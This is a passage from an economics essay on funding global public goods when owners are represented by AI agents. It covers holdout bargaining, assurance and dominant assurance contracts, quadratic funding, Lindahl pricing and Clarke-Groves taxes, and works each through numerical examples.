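Okada has a stronger reply to Dixit and Olson. When three owners join and one stays out, the four end up with 116 units in total instead of 128, so they can all gain by talking again. They could split the missing 12 units equally, which would give the outsider 47 and the others 27 each. Okada proves that if talks are unlikely to break down between rounds, there is an equilibrium in which everyone joins at once and reaches an efficient agreement. Under a further condition on what larger groups can gain, everyone eventually joins in every equilibrium of the type he studies.

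AI representatives fit this model well because they can keep negotiating with very little time or effort. But the holdout in this example finishes with 47 units, compared with 32 if everyone had joined at the start. Renegotiation recovers the lost value but gives each owner an even stronger reason to be the holdout. The owners in Okada's model also decide again each round whether to join, so none can commit to staying out permanently.

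Ellingsen and Paltseva think it should be uncontroversial that a party can refuse to hear or answer offers for as long as it likes. AI might make such refusals more credible. An owner could instruct its representative to ignore every proposal for a joint fund, and let the other owners inspect the program to confirm this. The first owner to do this in the four-player game pushes the others into paying. If two do it at the same time, nobody pays. Goldstein and Salib count credible commitment among the benefits of AI, but an owner can use it to stay out of a contract as well as to honor one.

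Being able to exclude non-contributors does not always end free-riding. In Ellingsen and Paltseva's example, two families share an island without electricity. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they split the cost of the good cable, each gains 8. If one family refuses to contribute, the other can buy a cable alone and keep the first family off it, but once the cable is there, both gain from agreeing on a price for access. If they split that gain equally, the buyer does best with the poor cable and ends up with 5, while the family that refused gets 10 instead of 8. So if AI monitoring turned some public goods into club goods, owners might still wait for someone else to invest and negotiate access later.

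The number of owners may matter. *Confining the Coase Theorem*, a later paper by Paltseva and Ellingsen, uses a different model of negotiation, in which two parties always reach an efficient outcome. With more than two, public goods can be underprovided because of what they call "strategic abstention from contracting".

### Cheap deals and free deals

The optimistic conclusion also depends on whether transaction costs are zero or just very low. Dixit and Olson find that even very small transaction costs eliminate the efficient equilibrium in their model. Anderlini and Felli explain another difficulty in *Transaction Costs and the Robustness of the Coase Theorem* (2001). If the parties have to spend money before they can negotiate, for example on working out what they want, they cannot recover it by the time they divide the gains. A party that expects to gain less than it would have to spend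 will not negotiate. The parties could first negotiate over who pays these costs, but preparing for that negotiation also costs money, so the same problem arises.

AI would make this objection unimportant when the owners and the stakes are large, because nobody would give up a billion-dollar gain to save a few dollars of computation. The objection matters more when a public good is worth very little to each of many people. Krier expects that work that now costs $10,000 in legal fees might one day cost pennies. But a good that brings a net benefit of one cent to each of ten billion people is worth $100 million in total, and none of them will spend two cents bargaining over it. Krier also proposes representatives that act for a whole city, which would spread the cost over more people, but the city would then need a way to make its residents pay.

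### Coalitions that leave someone out

In *Coalitional Power and Public Goods*, Ray and Vohra (2001) remove nearly every practical obstacle to agreement by assuming that everyone knows everything relevant and any group can sign a binding agreement. In their example, identical regions reduce pollution. A region gives up z²/2 to cut pollution by z, and every region gains the total of all regions' cuts. In a coalition of s regions, each member's cut benefits all s members, so they do best together if each cuts by s. The coalition then cuts s² in total, and each member gives up s²/2.

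If four regions all cooperate, they produce 16 in total at a cost of 8 each, so each gains 8. If one region leaves, the other three still find it worthwhile to cooperate and produce 9, while the region that left produces 1. It therefore gains 10 − 0.5 = 9.5, and the other three gain 10 − 4.5 = 5.5 each. The first region to have the chance will leave, although this lowers the total gain from 32 to 26.

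Five regions do cooperate fully, because none gains by leaving. If one left, the other four would again split into a group of three and one region on its own, and the region that left would get 10.5 instead of 12.5.

| Regions | Each region's gain if all cooperate | Most a region can get by breaking away | Coalitions that form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | all three |
| 4 | 8 | 9.5 | 1 and 3 |
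| 5 | 12.5 | 11 | all five |
| 6 | 18 | 25.5 | 1 and 5 |
| 7 | 24.5 | 27 | 2 and 5 |
| 8 | 32 | 29.5 | all eight |

Full cooperation next returns at 13 regions and then at 20. These numbers depend on the regions being identical and on this particular cost formula, so they don't show how many states should sign a treaty. The more general point is that members are tempted to leave an agreement that is likely to survive one departure, so a fragile agreement can keep everyone in.

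Ray and Vohra's results partly support the optimists. If 100 regions acted separately, each would gain 99.5, about 2% of the 5,000 each would gain from full cooperation. With bargaining, the regions in this example form at most seven coalitions, and their total gain is always more than a third of the maximum. Very large losses can't persist, because some region would then propose a deal for everyone and the others would accept it. A third of the maximum might be tolerable for pollution control, where each region's cuts help regardless of what the rest do. But for a weakest-link good, such as containing a pathogen, a single region outside the agreement could undo most of its value.

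The four regions can't prevent desertion by compensating the likely deserter in advance, because any of them could desert. Giving each region 9.5 units to stay would take 38 units, and there are only 32. Once one region has committed to standing alone, the other three can offer it 14 units to come back and still have 6 each. So renegotiation can restore efficiency, but only after a period of partial cooperation.

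The harm done in that period depends on what the regions do during it. Ray and Vohra give the example of a region that builds polluting factories, which it would have to tear down to rejoin. AI can rewrite a contract quickly, but it cannot so easily undo investments that owners made while they were outside it. If the good is protection from extinction, the catastrophe may come before the last owner has stated its terms for joining.

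### Values that only the owner knows

In the cases so far, everyone knows what the good is worth to everyone else. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, consider a yes-or-no decision that needs unanimous agreement, where only you know what going ahead is worth to you. They prove that if these values are independent of one another, then under mild conditions the chance that the group makes an efficient decision to go ahead falls towards zero as the group grows. They also give an example in which the chance falls to zero even though everybody knows that going ahead is efficient.

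Owners can gain by understating how much they value a good. In an invented example, a good costs 1.5 units per owner. Each owner values it at either 3 or 1, with equal probability, and only that owner knows which. In a large group the average value will be very close to 2, so the good is almost certainly worth buying. Owners who value it at 1 will agree to pay at most 1, so the others have to pay about 2 each. An owner who values it at 3 gains 1 by admitting this, but gains 2 by claiming a value of 1 if the good still goes ahead.

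In a group of two, the lie might well prevent a deal, but in a group of a million, one owner's answer almost never changes the outcome. Owners who value the good highly therefore pretend to value it little, and the fund collects 1 unit per owner and falls short. Unanimity prevents anyone from openly staying out while the others pay, but owners can still free-ride by understating what the good is worth to them.

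Krier proposes a "bargaining club" for a related problem, in which homeowners demand absurd prices before they let a developer build. Each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and the software makes the developer one offer with the same payment for everyone. Krier says that homeowners then do best by answering honestly. But if everybody must consent, the payment has to be at least as high as the highest number entered, so whoever enters that number can gain by raising it. The club could remove this incentive by fixing the payment in advance, but larger clubs would then be less likely to agree. If each homeowner has a 1% chance of wanting more than the fixed payment, a club of 10 agrees about 90% of the time and a club of 500 less than 1% of the time.

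The assumption of independent values is less realistic for catastrophe prevention than for moral public goods. In the earlier examples of catastrophe prevention, the amount a selfish owner would pay depends mostly on its share of the world and on a risk that is the same for everyone, so anyone who knows the owner's holdings could work it out. Private values are a bigger obstacle for moral public goods, because nobody can tell from an owner's holdings how much it cares about strangers.

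Owners may also not know their own values precisely. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish a user who cannot fully state their preferences from an agent that misunderstands them. They expect agents to do better for a home seller, who cares mainly about price and speed, than for a buyer, who may care about dozens of things. Putting a value on a small reduction in extinction risk seems closer to the buyer's problem, or harder.

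Suppose AI could also let others verify what an owner's representative believes the good is worth. Krier mentions zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing anything else. Such a proof could show that a representative had followed its program, but not that the program contained the owner's real preferences. An owner who cared a lot about the good could send a representative that didn't know this.

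If owners could also verify each other's real preferences, those who place a low value on the good would gladly prove it to get a smaller bill. The others would then take a refusal to be checked as a sign of a high value, so keeping values secret would no longer help anyone. This would remove the obstacle that Mailath and Postlewaite identified, but it would not make anybody pay. An owner known to value the good at 3 could still decline to contribute 2 if the other 999,999 owners would go ahead without that contribution. The others could threaten to cancel the project, but they would lose far more by carrying out the threat than by going without one contribution.

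Krier's remedies for holdouts mostly don't rely on voluntary agreement. People who repeatedly name extreme prices would lose voting weight or pay a fee. In one version of the fee, an owner who declares that its property is worth $10 million has to pay tax on that amount. Any coalition that blocks a project would have to compensate everyone harmed by the blocking. These rules might work well in a city, but an owner who can refuse a deal can also refuse to pay the fee unless somebody can compel it. Dixit and Olson also need a form of coercion to restore efficiency in their model, and Paltseva and Ellingsen propose that individuals should not own the right to take every action they please. Some contracts are designed to make joining worthwhile without compulsion, by making each owner's contribution depend on what the others promise.

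## Voluntary contracts and funding rules

An organizer who wants owners to pay for a public good can set terms in advance that make each owner's payment depend on what the others promise or give. Economists have proposed several such designs, and most work well in theory for a few owners who know how much the others value the good.

### Assurance contracts

An *assurance contract* is a promise to pay for a good that binds only if enough others make the same promise. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, gives the example of a town that needs a six-foot dike to hold back a river. A resident has two reasons not to help. The work is wasted if too few neighbours join in, and the dike will hold without this resident if enough do. An assurance contract removes the first reason. The mayor can remove the second by announcing that work will start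 only if everybody in town agrees, because then no resident can leave the work to the others.

Forethought points out that such a unanimous contract is brittle. If each of a million owners has a one-in-a-million chance of refusing by mistake, the contract fails 63% of the time. A lower threshold, such as 90%, tolerates mistakes but again gives owners a reason to free-ride.

Forethought models this as a single vote. Each of N owners values a dollar spent on the shared good as much as m dollars spent on themselves. If at least K owners sign, each signer pays $1 and K dollars go to the good. For simplicity, the model assumes any money above K is wasted. The good is then worth B = m × K to every owner, whether or not they signed. If fewer than K sign, nobody pays.

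A signature brings its owner a benefit in only one case, when exactly K − 1 others sign. The owner then gains B − 1. If K or more others sign, the owner pays $1 for nothing. If all owners sign with the same probability, that probability settles where the two cases balance:

Pr[exactly K − 1 others sign] × (B − 1) = Pr[at least K others sign]

Take 1,000 owners who value the shared good at 1% of private spending, with a threshold of 900. B is then $9, and each owner has 999 others to consider:

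Pr[exactly 899 of 999 sign] × 8 = Pr[at least 900 of 999 sign]

This holds when each owner signs with probability of about 89.5%. The expected number of signers is then 895, just short of the threshold, and the contract succeeds about 33% of the time.

| Owners | Value of the shared good relative to private spending | Benefit to each owner for $1 | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | $9 | 33% |
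| 100 million | 0.1% | $90,000 | 99% |
| 100 million | 0.001% | $900 | about 0.1% |

Forethought gives the last figure as 0.001%, but its equation gives about 0.001 as a fraction, or 0.1%, so the percent sign is probably a mistake. Either way, the contract almost always fails, even though it offers every signer $900 of benefit for $1.

But one signature hardly ever decides the outcome. With 100 million owners, the number of signers typically varies by about 3,000 either way, so the chance that one signature is decisive is at most about 1 in 7,500. For an even chance of success, the good has to be worth roughly $3,800 to each owner for every dollar paid, compared with about $12 when there are 1,000 owners.

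For moral public goods, a larger population still helps on balance. Each additional owner brings another dollar, so the benefit per dollar paid grows faster than the difficulty of getting enough owners to sign. A larger population doesn't help in the same way with protection from catastrophe when owners divide a fixed world. In the earlier example of ten owners, full protection was worth three times its cost to each of them, and the ratio would be the same for 1,000. But the contract succeeds 88% of the time when nine of ten owners must sign, and less than once in 100,000 tries when 900 of 1,000 must sign.

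These figures assume that all owners behave alike. Tabarrok describes other equilibria, in which exactly K owners sign and nobody gains by switching. The good is then certain to be funded. AI representatives could use a public lottery to choose the K signers, but this amounts to a unanimous contract among those chosen, so one refusal would make it fail. If the organizer promised to draw a replacement for anyone who refused, those chosen would gain by refusing.

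### Refunds and bonuses

Owners don't all have to pledge the same amount. Bagnoli and Lipman (1987), in *Provision of Public Goods*, study a rule under which each person pledges any amount towards a streetlight. The town builds it if the pledges cover the cost and otherwise returns the money.

Suppose a shared light costs 80 and is worth 60 to one neighbour and 50 to another. If they pledge 45 and 35, neither gains by changing their pledge, because pledging less would lose the light and pledging more would waste money. Two pledges of zero are also a Nash equilibrium, because neither neighbour would buy the light alone. Bagnoli and Lipman exclude such failures by assuming that people avoid any pledge that another pledge always matches or beats, and that they allow for small mistakes by others. The remaining outcomes are efficient and are exactly the *core*, the set of outcomes that no group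 could improve on by leaving with its own money. The proof assumes that everybody knows what the light is worth to everybody else.

Tabarrok's own design, the *dominant assurance contract*, adds a bonus that signers receive if the contract fails. An entrepreneur sets a price S, a bonus F and a threshold K. If at least K people accept, each pays S and the entrepreneur provides the good. If fewer accept, the entrepreneur pays each of them F.

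In the example from Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), the good is worth $100 to each person and costs each signer $80. If the contract requires everyone to sign, a signer collects the bonus when someone else refuses and gains $20 when everyone else accepts, while refusing brings nothing. Signing is therefore the best choice whatever the others do, which is what "dominant" means here. If people reason this way, the entrepreneur never has to pay a bonus.

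With a threshold below 100%, an owner who expects the others to reach it still does better by staying out. Forethought concludes that the bonus would change little, because it applies only when the good goes unfunded. That seems too pessimistic about the success rate. Adding a bonus of F dollars to Forethought's model changes the balance to

Pr[exactly K − 1 others sign] × B + F = (1 + F) × Pr[at least K − 1 others sign]

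For the 100 million owners who would each gain $900, a 20-cent bonus raises the chance of success from 0.1% to about 25%. But the organizer would expect to pay about $14 million in bonuses to raise about $22 million for the public good. Forethought is nearly right about the money, because in a very large group the contract raises little more than it pays out. Owners whose signatures almost never matter will sign only if their expected bonus roughly covers their expected payment.

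Uncertainty about values has a similar effect. Tabarrok considers a group in which each person values the good at somewhere between $0 and $1, and only that person knows the figure. The entrepreneur then does best to require about half of them to accept, and the contract succeeds about half the time. Tabarrok says the expected profit grows in proportion to the number of people, but a forum post, *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, shows that it grows only with the square root of that number. With 100 people, the good is worth $50 in total, and the entrepreneur can expect about $2 after bonuses but before paying for the good. With a million people, the total value rises to $500,000, but the expected profit rises only to about $200.

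The problem disappears if the entrepreneur knows that everybody values the good at more than some minimum. If everybody values it at between $1 and $2, for example, the entrepreneur can charge each person $0.999 under a unanimous contract. The post therefore suggests that very capable AI might make these contracts work better, by predicting what each party wants or reading the code of the parties' agents.

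Laboratory results are encouraging for small groups. In *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) gave groups of ten students two minutes to fund a project costing 300 experimental dollars. Each student privately learned what the project was worth to them, between 20 and 100, and everyone could watch the pledges come in. Every project was worth funding because its total value to the group was at least 469.

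| | Projects funded | Average shortfall of failed projects |
|---|---|---|
| Refund only | 43.5% | 86 |
| Refund plus 20% bonus | 60.5% | 29 |
| Refund plus 20% bonus on first-minute pledges only | 67.0% | 50 |

The difference between the two bonus schemes may be due to chance, but the early bonus was cheaper. It cost about 40 per failed project, or 13 averaged over all projects. The extra successes were worth about 70 per project to the group, after project costs. In campaigns that offered only a refund, people who saw few early pledges were less likely to pledge later. The early bonus got contributions started, and people kept contributing after it expired.

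Tabarrok presents these bonuses as a challenge to Samuelson's conclusion that no decentralized pricing system can determine how much of a public good to buy, according to Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026). The experiment supports this challenge for ten people and a project worth about twice its cost. It does not test groups so large that one pledge almost never affects whether the project is funded. Funding rates tended to fall in later periods under all three schemes, as people increasingly waited until the last seconds to pledge.

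### Matching gifts with outside money

Assurance contracts need a definite project and price. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl designed *quadratic funding* for sponsors who have money but do not know which public goods people want, and set it out in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018). People give what they like to each project, and if the gifts to a project are c₁, c₂, …, cₙ, it receives

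F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

A project that receives a hundred gifts of $1 gets $10,000, of which the sponsor pays $9,900, while a project that receives a single gift of $100 gets only $100. The formula rewards broad support because people underfund goods that many of them want when each acts alone.

The exact form comes from the incentive to give. One more dollar from owner i raises the project's funding by √F/√cᵢ dollars. If the owner values each dollar of funding at vᵢ, it keeps giving until vᵢ × √F/√cᵢ = 1, or equivalently √cᵢ = vᵢ√F. Adding this up over all owners gives

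√F = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) × √F

so the values must add up to 1, the cost of another dollar of funding. That is the Samuelson condition for the right amount of a public good, and selfish owners reach it without anyone asking them what they want.

The weak point of quadratic funding is the amount the sponsor must pay. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) notes that in practice the formula calls for more money than the matching pool contains. *Optimal Allocation of Limited Funds in Quadratic Funding* (2022) examines a version that distributes only the money in the pool and uses people's gifts to decide how to divide it. The paper shows that this is the best way to divide a limited pool, but it cannot make the pool large enough. Forethought asks where the outside money would come from if no government collected taxes. A rich owner could volunteer the money, but would then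 be paying for everyone else's benefit.

Quadratic funding also depends on the sponsor knowing that each donor is a separate person. An owner who splits $100 equally among a hundred false identities gets the same $9,900 match as a hundred real donors giving $1 each. Owners with many AI agents could do this easily unless the sponsor checked donors' identities.

### A rule for people who want to do their part

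Some owners may want to contribute fairly but not know how much that is. In *Distributed public goods provision* (2020), Christiano proposes that each person give 100 times what they would personally gain if the good had 1% more funding. For example, if 1% more funding would make Wikipedia worth 10 cents a year more to someone, they should give it $10 a year.

Under the rule, owner i gives y × vᵢ, where y is the good's total funding and vᵢ is what the owner gains from one more dollar of funding. If everybody follows the rule, the good gets the efficient amount, because at that level the owners' gains add up to 1 and their gifts add up to y. Christiano assumes that more funding never hurts anyone, that each extra dollar helps less than the one before, and that the amounts are small enough for a dollar to matter equally to everyone.

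The table applies his rule to the earlier example of ten equal owners paying to avoid catastrophe. The future is worth 1,000 units, and the risk of catastrophe is 10% if nobody pays.

| Owners who follow the rule | Each follower pays | Risk left | Each follower expects | Each of the others expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 1% | 96.7 | – |
| 9 | 2.4 | 1.1% | 96.4 | 98.9 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2% | 94.8 | 98.0 |
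| 2 | 3.5 | 5% | 91.5 | 95.0 |
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 10% | 90.0 | 90.0 |

The rule fails gradually, unlike an assurance contract. If half the owners refuse to follow it, the followers are still much better off than if nobody paid. Christiano also proves that newcomers who try to manipulate the followers cannot leave them worse off than before, because a follower never pays more for extra funding than that funding is worth to it.

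But each person who follows the rule would do better by abandoning it. Christiano acknowledges this, writing that his criteria "say nothing at all about incentives" and that following the rule would be a kind of generosity. Others also can't easily check whether someone is following it, since they can't see how much that person benefits. An owner's AI could work out the right payment far more easily than a person can, so the rule might suit owners who already want to contribute, but it gives other owners no reason to start.

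### What an impossibility theorem rules out

Christiano's rule divides the cost as a *Lindahl mechanism* does, with each participant paying a price per unit equal to what one more unit is worth to them. Economists have designed games whose equilibria produce this division even among selfish people. Saijo and Yamato (2009), in *Fundamental impossibility theorems on voluntary participation*, object that these games assume everyone has to play.

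In one example, two people start with 3 and 4 units. Their utilities are x + 2 ln y and x + 3 ln y, where x is a person's private spending and y is the amount of the public good. If both take part, they contribute 2 and 3 units, so y is 5.

| | Utility if both take part | Utility from staying out alone |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 4.22 | 5.20 |
| Second person | 5.83 | 6.08 |

Each prefers to stay out when the other takes part. Saijo and Yamato prove that for utilities of this form, a Lindahl mechanism always gives at least one person in a group of any size a reason to leave. For another common form, full participation can be stable, but the range of preferences that allows it shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

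Their broadest theorem covers many other mechanisms. It assumes that when one more owner joins, the total paid by the existing participants does not rise. Under this condition, an owner will not join if, when staying out, they value more private spending at least as much as more of the public good. A unanimous assurance contract violates the condition because the last signature raises everyone else's payment from zero to the full amount. Arrangements in which owners promise to give more if others do also violate it, so the theorem doesn't rule out the designs that seem most promising.

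Saijo and Yamato assume that participants know one another's preferences and holdings, and leave private information for separate study. They also accept that a designer could secure full participation by cancelling the good unless everyone joined, provided that the designer could stop the participants from producing it themselves. Otherwise, if someone stayed out, the owners who had joined would be tempted to produce it anyway. Goods that come in a single fixed size are another exception. Nishimura and Shinohara (2006) report that efficient equilibria exist for these goods, although not everyone need take part in them.

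People in some experiments cooperated when the theory predicts they would not. Saijo and Yamato attribute this to spite, meaning a willingness to accept a loss to hurt someone else. Owners who instruct their AI only to increase their own holdings would lose this source of cooperation, because the AI would not accept such a loss.

### Giving a little at a time

Owners can also pay in instalments and stop if the others stop. Suppose the ten owners who can each give 1 unit towards protection agree to give half a unit, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on. Each unit costs its giver 1 and is worth 0.3 to each of the ten.

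An owner who skips the quarter-unit instalment gains 0.175, because it keeps 0.25 but loses its own 0.075 share of the benefit. If everyone then stops, it loses a net gain of 0.5 from the later instalments, which would have added up to another quarter unit from each owner, so it contributes. The same comparison holds at every later step, and after ten rounds the owners have given 99.9% of the full amount.

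Matthews (2011), in *Achievable Outcomes of Dynamic Contribution Games*, studies games in which players can add to their contributions but never take them back, and everyone sees what everyone has given. When the benefits rise smoothly with total contributions and the rounds are short enough, players can almost immediately get as close as they like to any efficient outcome in the core, though they never quite reach it if they discount the future at all. AI representatives could complete thousands of rounds in the time people need for one, so their speed would help.

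However, Matthews finds that the same conditions that make good outcomes possible also allow many inefficient outcomes to arise in equilibrium. Real money also can't be halved forever. If everyone knows which payment is the last, a selfish owner will skip it, which removes the reason to make the payment before it, and so on back to the first payment.

Large groups have a harder problem because, in the example, one missed payment makes everybody stop paying, so a single faulty agent could end the scheme. If the owners instead agree to continue after a few missed payments, somebody will deliberately miss a few. Forethought says it has spent less time on designs with many rounds and leaves open whether one could work.

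Hiding the order of payments might help with the last-payment problem. In *Efficient Public Good Provision Between and Within Groups* (2024), groups of players contribute one after another without knowing their place in the sequence, and each sees only what a few groups just before it gave. If everyone gives unless they see that someone before them did not, even selfish players may give, because they expect about half the others to come later and copy them. With many small groups, this works if the good returns at least a little over twice its cost. The ten owners' protection returns three times its cost, so it would qualify if there were enough owners, but an owner who found out that it was last would keep its money.

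### Programs that can read each other

Assurance contracts make each party's payment depend on whether enough others sign, and AI agents could make payments depend on the other agents' programs as well. Moshe Tennenholtz developed this idea in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Each player in a game submits a program, and each program can read the others before it chooses an action. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a different one.

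*A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proves that two players who can make their commitments depend on each other's can reach any feasible outcome that gives each at least as much as it could guarantee itself alone. The commitments are voluntary, and a player who makes none can still play the game.

The same method works for the ten owners. Each submits a program that contributes only if all nine others have submitted the same program. An owner who submits anything else cancels the contributions and ends up with 10 units instead of 12. This is in effect a unanimous assurance contract that needs no court to enforce it, as long as the program that others can read actually controls the money. It is also just as brittle, because a harmless difference in one owner's code would stop all the payments. Programs could instead check whether the others will behave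 the same way, but no general method can predict what every possible program will do.

Being able to commit doesn't determine what owners commit to. Suppose nine owners submit programs that contribute if at least eight of the others do, and the tenth submits one that never contributes. None of the nine can do better by changing its program, because if it refused to contribute, the other eight would too, and it would end up with 10 units instead of 11.7. The tenth can free-ride safely unless another owner has also committed never to contribute.

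### Changing one's values to avoid the bill

If AI made everyone's values easy to read, an organizer could avoid mistaken refusals by offering a unanimous contract only to the owners who were certain to accept it. Forethought sees a new way to free-ride here, in which an owner who expects the offer alters its own values so that it no longer cares about the good. Because the owner would then refuse to pay, the organizer leaves it out and the others fund the good without it. By its original values, the owner gets the good for free.

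In the earlier example of a million owners with a galaxy each, an owner gets about 1 unit of value more this way than the 1,000 it would get by contributing, judged by its original values. But every owner has the same incentive, and if they all act on it, nobody funds the good and each gets 1.

Forethought proposes that the organizer commit in advance to making the offer to everyone who has ever cared about the good, and to cancelling the deal if any of them refuses. An owner who changed their values and then refused would end the deal instead of getting a free ride. The organizer would need to verify each owner's past values as well as their current ones.

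When the gains are this large, the threat need not be very believable. An owner would risk losing 999 units to gain about 1, so even a 0.2% chance that the organizer would really cancel is enough to deter it. For the 1,000 owners who could each get $9 of benefit for $1, the chance would have to be above about 11%. Honest changes of mind are a greater difficulty. Among a million owners, a few will probably change their minds honestly, and under the organizer's rule any one of them would cancel the deal for everyone. If the organizer made exceptions for them, strategic owners could pretend to have changed their minds honestly too.

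The answer also creates a race between the organizer and any owner who wants to free-ride. An owner who irreversibly changes its values before the organizer commits can no longer be deterred, and the organizer then has every reason to go ahead without it. The organizer therefore wants to commit before any owner has changed. Forethought thinks this problem may have no solution, which is one of its reasons for preferring taxation to voluntary contracts.

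The argument applies mainly to moral public goods. A selfish owner wants to avoid extinction because of what it owns, and it could lose that interest only by ceasing to care about its own future. Few owners would do that to avoid paying for a vaccine programme. For goods that owners want only on moral grounds, an organizer could charge owners according to their holdings instead of their values, so that they would save nothing by changing their values. But an owner who no longer cared about the good would pay only if compelled.

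## Taxation by a government

In the four-player game, an owner who stays out of a deal among the other three ends up with 44 units, while they get 24 each. A government can prevent this by taking all 20 units from every owner and putting them into the common fund, which leaves each with 32. Because nobody can stay out, owners who would have paid but feared that others wouldn't no longer have a reason to hold back. People can therefore, like the nobles, favour a tax that they would never pay voluntarily.

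David Hume doubted that a thousand people could agree to drain a meadow, and he thought government was the remedy. Anomaly quotes his reason, that rulers have an interest in the good of "any considerable part of their subjects". This may be too hopeful. Being able to tax doesn't mean a ruler knows how much of a good to buy or how to divide the cost, and a ruler who can collect money for flood defences can also spend it on palaces.

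### Dividing the bill by what each owner gains

Suppose three owners, Ada, Ben and Cleo, want a public good that costs 12 per unit. When they have q units, a little more is worth 10 − q per unit to Ada, 8 − q to Ben and 6 − q to Cleo. None of them would buy any alone. By the Samuelson condition, the right amount is where

(10 − q) + (8 − q) + (6 − q) = 12

which gives q = 4.

The government could split the cost equally, so that each person pays 4 per unit, and let the three vote on the amount. Ada would want 6 units, Ben 4 and Cleo 2, so a majority would settle on 4. That is the right amount only because Ben's value happens to equal the average. If Ada's value started at 16 instead of 10, the right amount would be 6, but the majority would still settle on 4, because Ada has only one vote however much she values the good.

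In 1919, the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl proposed charging people different prices for the same good. Each person's *Lindahl price* is what one more unit is worth to them at the efficient amount. Here the prices are 6 for Ada, 4 for Ben and 2 for Cleo, which add up to the full cost of a unit, 12. At those prices all three want 4 units, and each gains 8 after paying.

To set the prices, though, the government has to ask people what the good is worth to them, and their bills depend on their answers. The table shows what happens if owners understate their values by 3.

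| Reports | Units bought | Ada's gain | Ben's gain | Cleo's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Only Ada understates | 3 | 13.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| All understate | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

By understating, Ada loses one unit of the good but cuts her price from 6 to 4. The other two owners have the same incentive, and if all three understate, each ends up with less than half of what they would have gained had everyone been honest. Forcing owners to pay therefore doesn't remove the incentive to understate that they had when they bargained.

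### The Clarke-Groves tax

In the early 1970s, the economists Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves found a way to make it in each owner's interest to report honestly how much they would gain from a public good. The government fixes each owner's share of the cost in advance, so that reports can't change it, and buys the amount that maximizes the total reported gain. It then charges each owner for the loss that their report causes to everyone else.

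Suppose each person pays a fixed share of 4 per unit. If everyone reports honestly, the government again buys 4 units. Without Ada's report, the government would have bought 3 units, and Ben and Cleo would have gained 9 between them. With 4 units they gain only 8, so Ada owes a tax of 1. Without Cleo's report, the government would have bought 5 units, and Ada and Ben would have gained 25 instead of 24, so Cleo also owes a tax of 1. Ben's report doesn't change the number of units, so he owes no tax.

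| | Value of 4 units | Share of the cost | Clarke-Groves tax | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 32 | 16 | 1 | 15 |
| Ben | 24 | 16 | 0 | 8 |
| Cleo | 16 | 16 | 1 | −1 |

If Ada understates by 3 now, the government buys 3 units and she avoids the tax, but her gain falls from 15 to 13.5. The tax makes her bear any loss her report causes the others, so her own gain is highest when the total gain is highest, whatever the others report.

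Cleo would have been better off without the good at all. She would leave if she could, so the scheme needs a government that can stop her.

The government also can't return the 2 units of tax to the three owners without rewarding dishonesty, because each could then gain by changing a report to increase the others' taxes. Economists usually suggest giving the money to outsiders, but a global public good affects everyone, so there are no outsiders. If the government destroys the money, the three owners gain 22 in total instead of 24. The waste per person is usually small when there are many small owners, because one report hardly affects the amount of the good provided. It could be large if a few owners held most of the world's resources.

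Collusion is a more serious problem. If Ada and Cleo agree to claim the same values as Ben, the government still buys 4 units, and neither owes any tax. That agreement harms nobody, but other agreements would. Suppose a yes-or-no project would harm Ben by 20. If Ada and Cleo each claim that it is worth 1,000 to them, it goes ahead, and neither pays a Clarke-Groves tax because the other's claim alone would have been enough. AI representatives that can easily negotiate over public goods can also easily agree on what to claim.

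### Estimating values with AI

Governments now estimate the value of public goods partly with surveys, which work badly. Anomaly cites one in which some people offered more for each of three wilderness areas separately than for all three together. AI could ask better questions and check the answers against what people do. But Goldstein and Salib, who are generally optimistic about AI, follow the economist Friedrich Hayek in arguing that people can't simply state much of what they know about their own wants, and that some of this knowledge may not exist until they choose between things at actual prices. People have never faced such a choice for most public goods.

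Good estimates would help most in setting the fixed shares. If the government already knew enough to set them at 6, 4 and 2, all three owners would want 4 units, nobody would owe a Clarke-Groves tax, and Cleo would gain 8 instead of losing 1. Small errors in the estimates would lead to only small taxes.

However, this works only if Ada can't influence the estimate of her value. If she can get her share lowered from 6 to 5, with Ben and Cleo each paying 0.5 more, she saves 3.75 even after the Clarke-Groves tax. She might train her agent on records that leave out everything she has ever said in favour of the good. The agent would then sincerely report a low value, and an inspector would find no lies. She could also have it turn down purchases that would reveal her concern for the good. A government would do better to base her share on things she can't easily change, such as her holdings or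 the values that similar owners report.

Andrei and Garlappi (2025), in *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, avoid asking owners for private information. Each owner receives a payment equal to

(own contribution − average contribution) × price

which becomes a charge if the owner contributes less than average. The charges and payments always cancel out, so there is no leftover money. In the example of the ten owners who can each pay 1 unit for protection, a price of 1 is enough. An owner who refuses while the other nine pay would have ended with 12.7 units, but now owes 0.9 and ends with 11.8. Contributing gives it 12, so everyone contributes, and no money changes hands.

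Their full scheme adjusts the price to results that everyone can observe, such as a change in temperature. This lets owners act on what they privately know about how well a measure works. The regulator still has to know what the result is worth to society, and they assume everyone values it equally. The scheme therefore does little for moral public goods, where the main uncertainty is how much each owner cares.

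### Leaders who need many supporters

Forethought favours spreading power widely while keeping governments that can tax. For example, the million galaxy owners could vote to tax themselves at 100%. The essay warns against dividing the future into millions of independent communities, which would face the same free-rider problem as individual owners because nobody could compel them to contribute.

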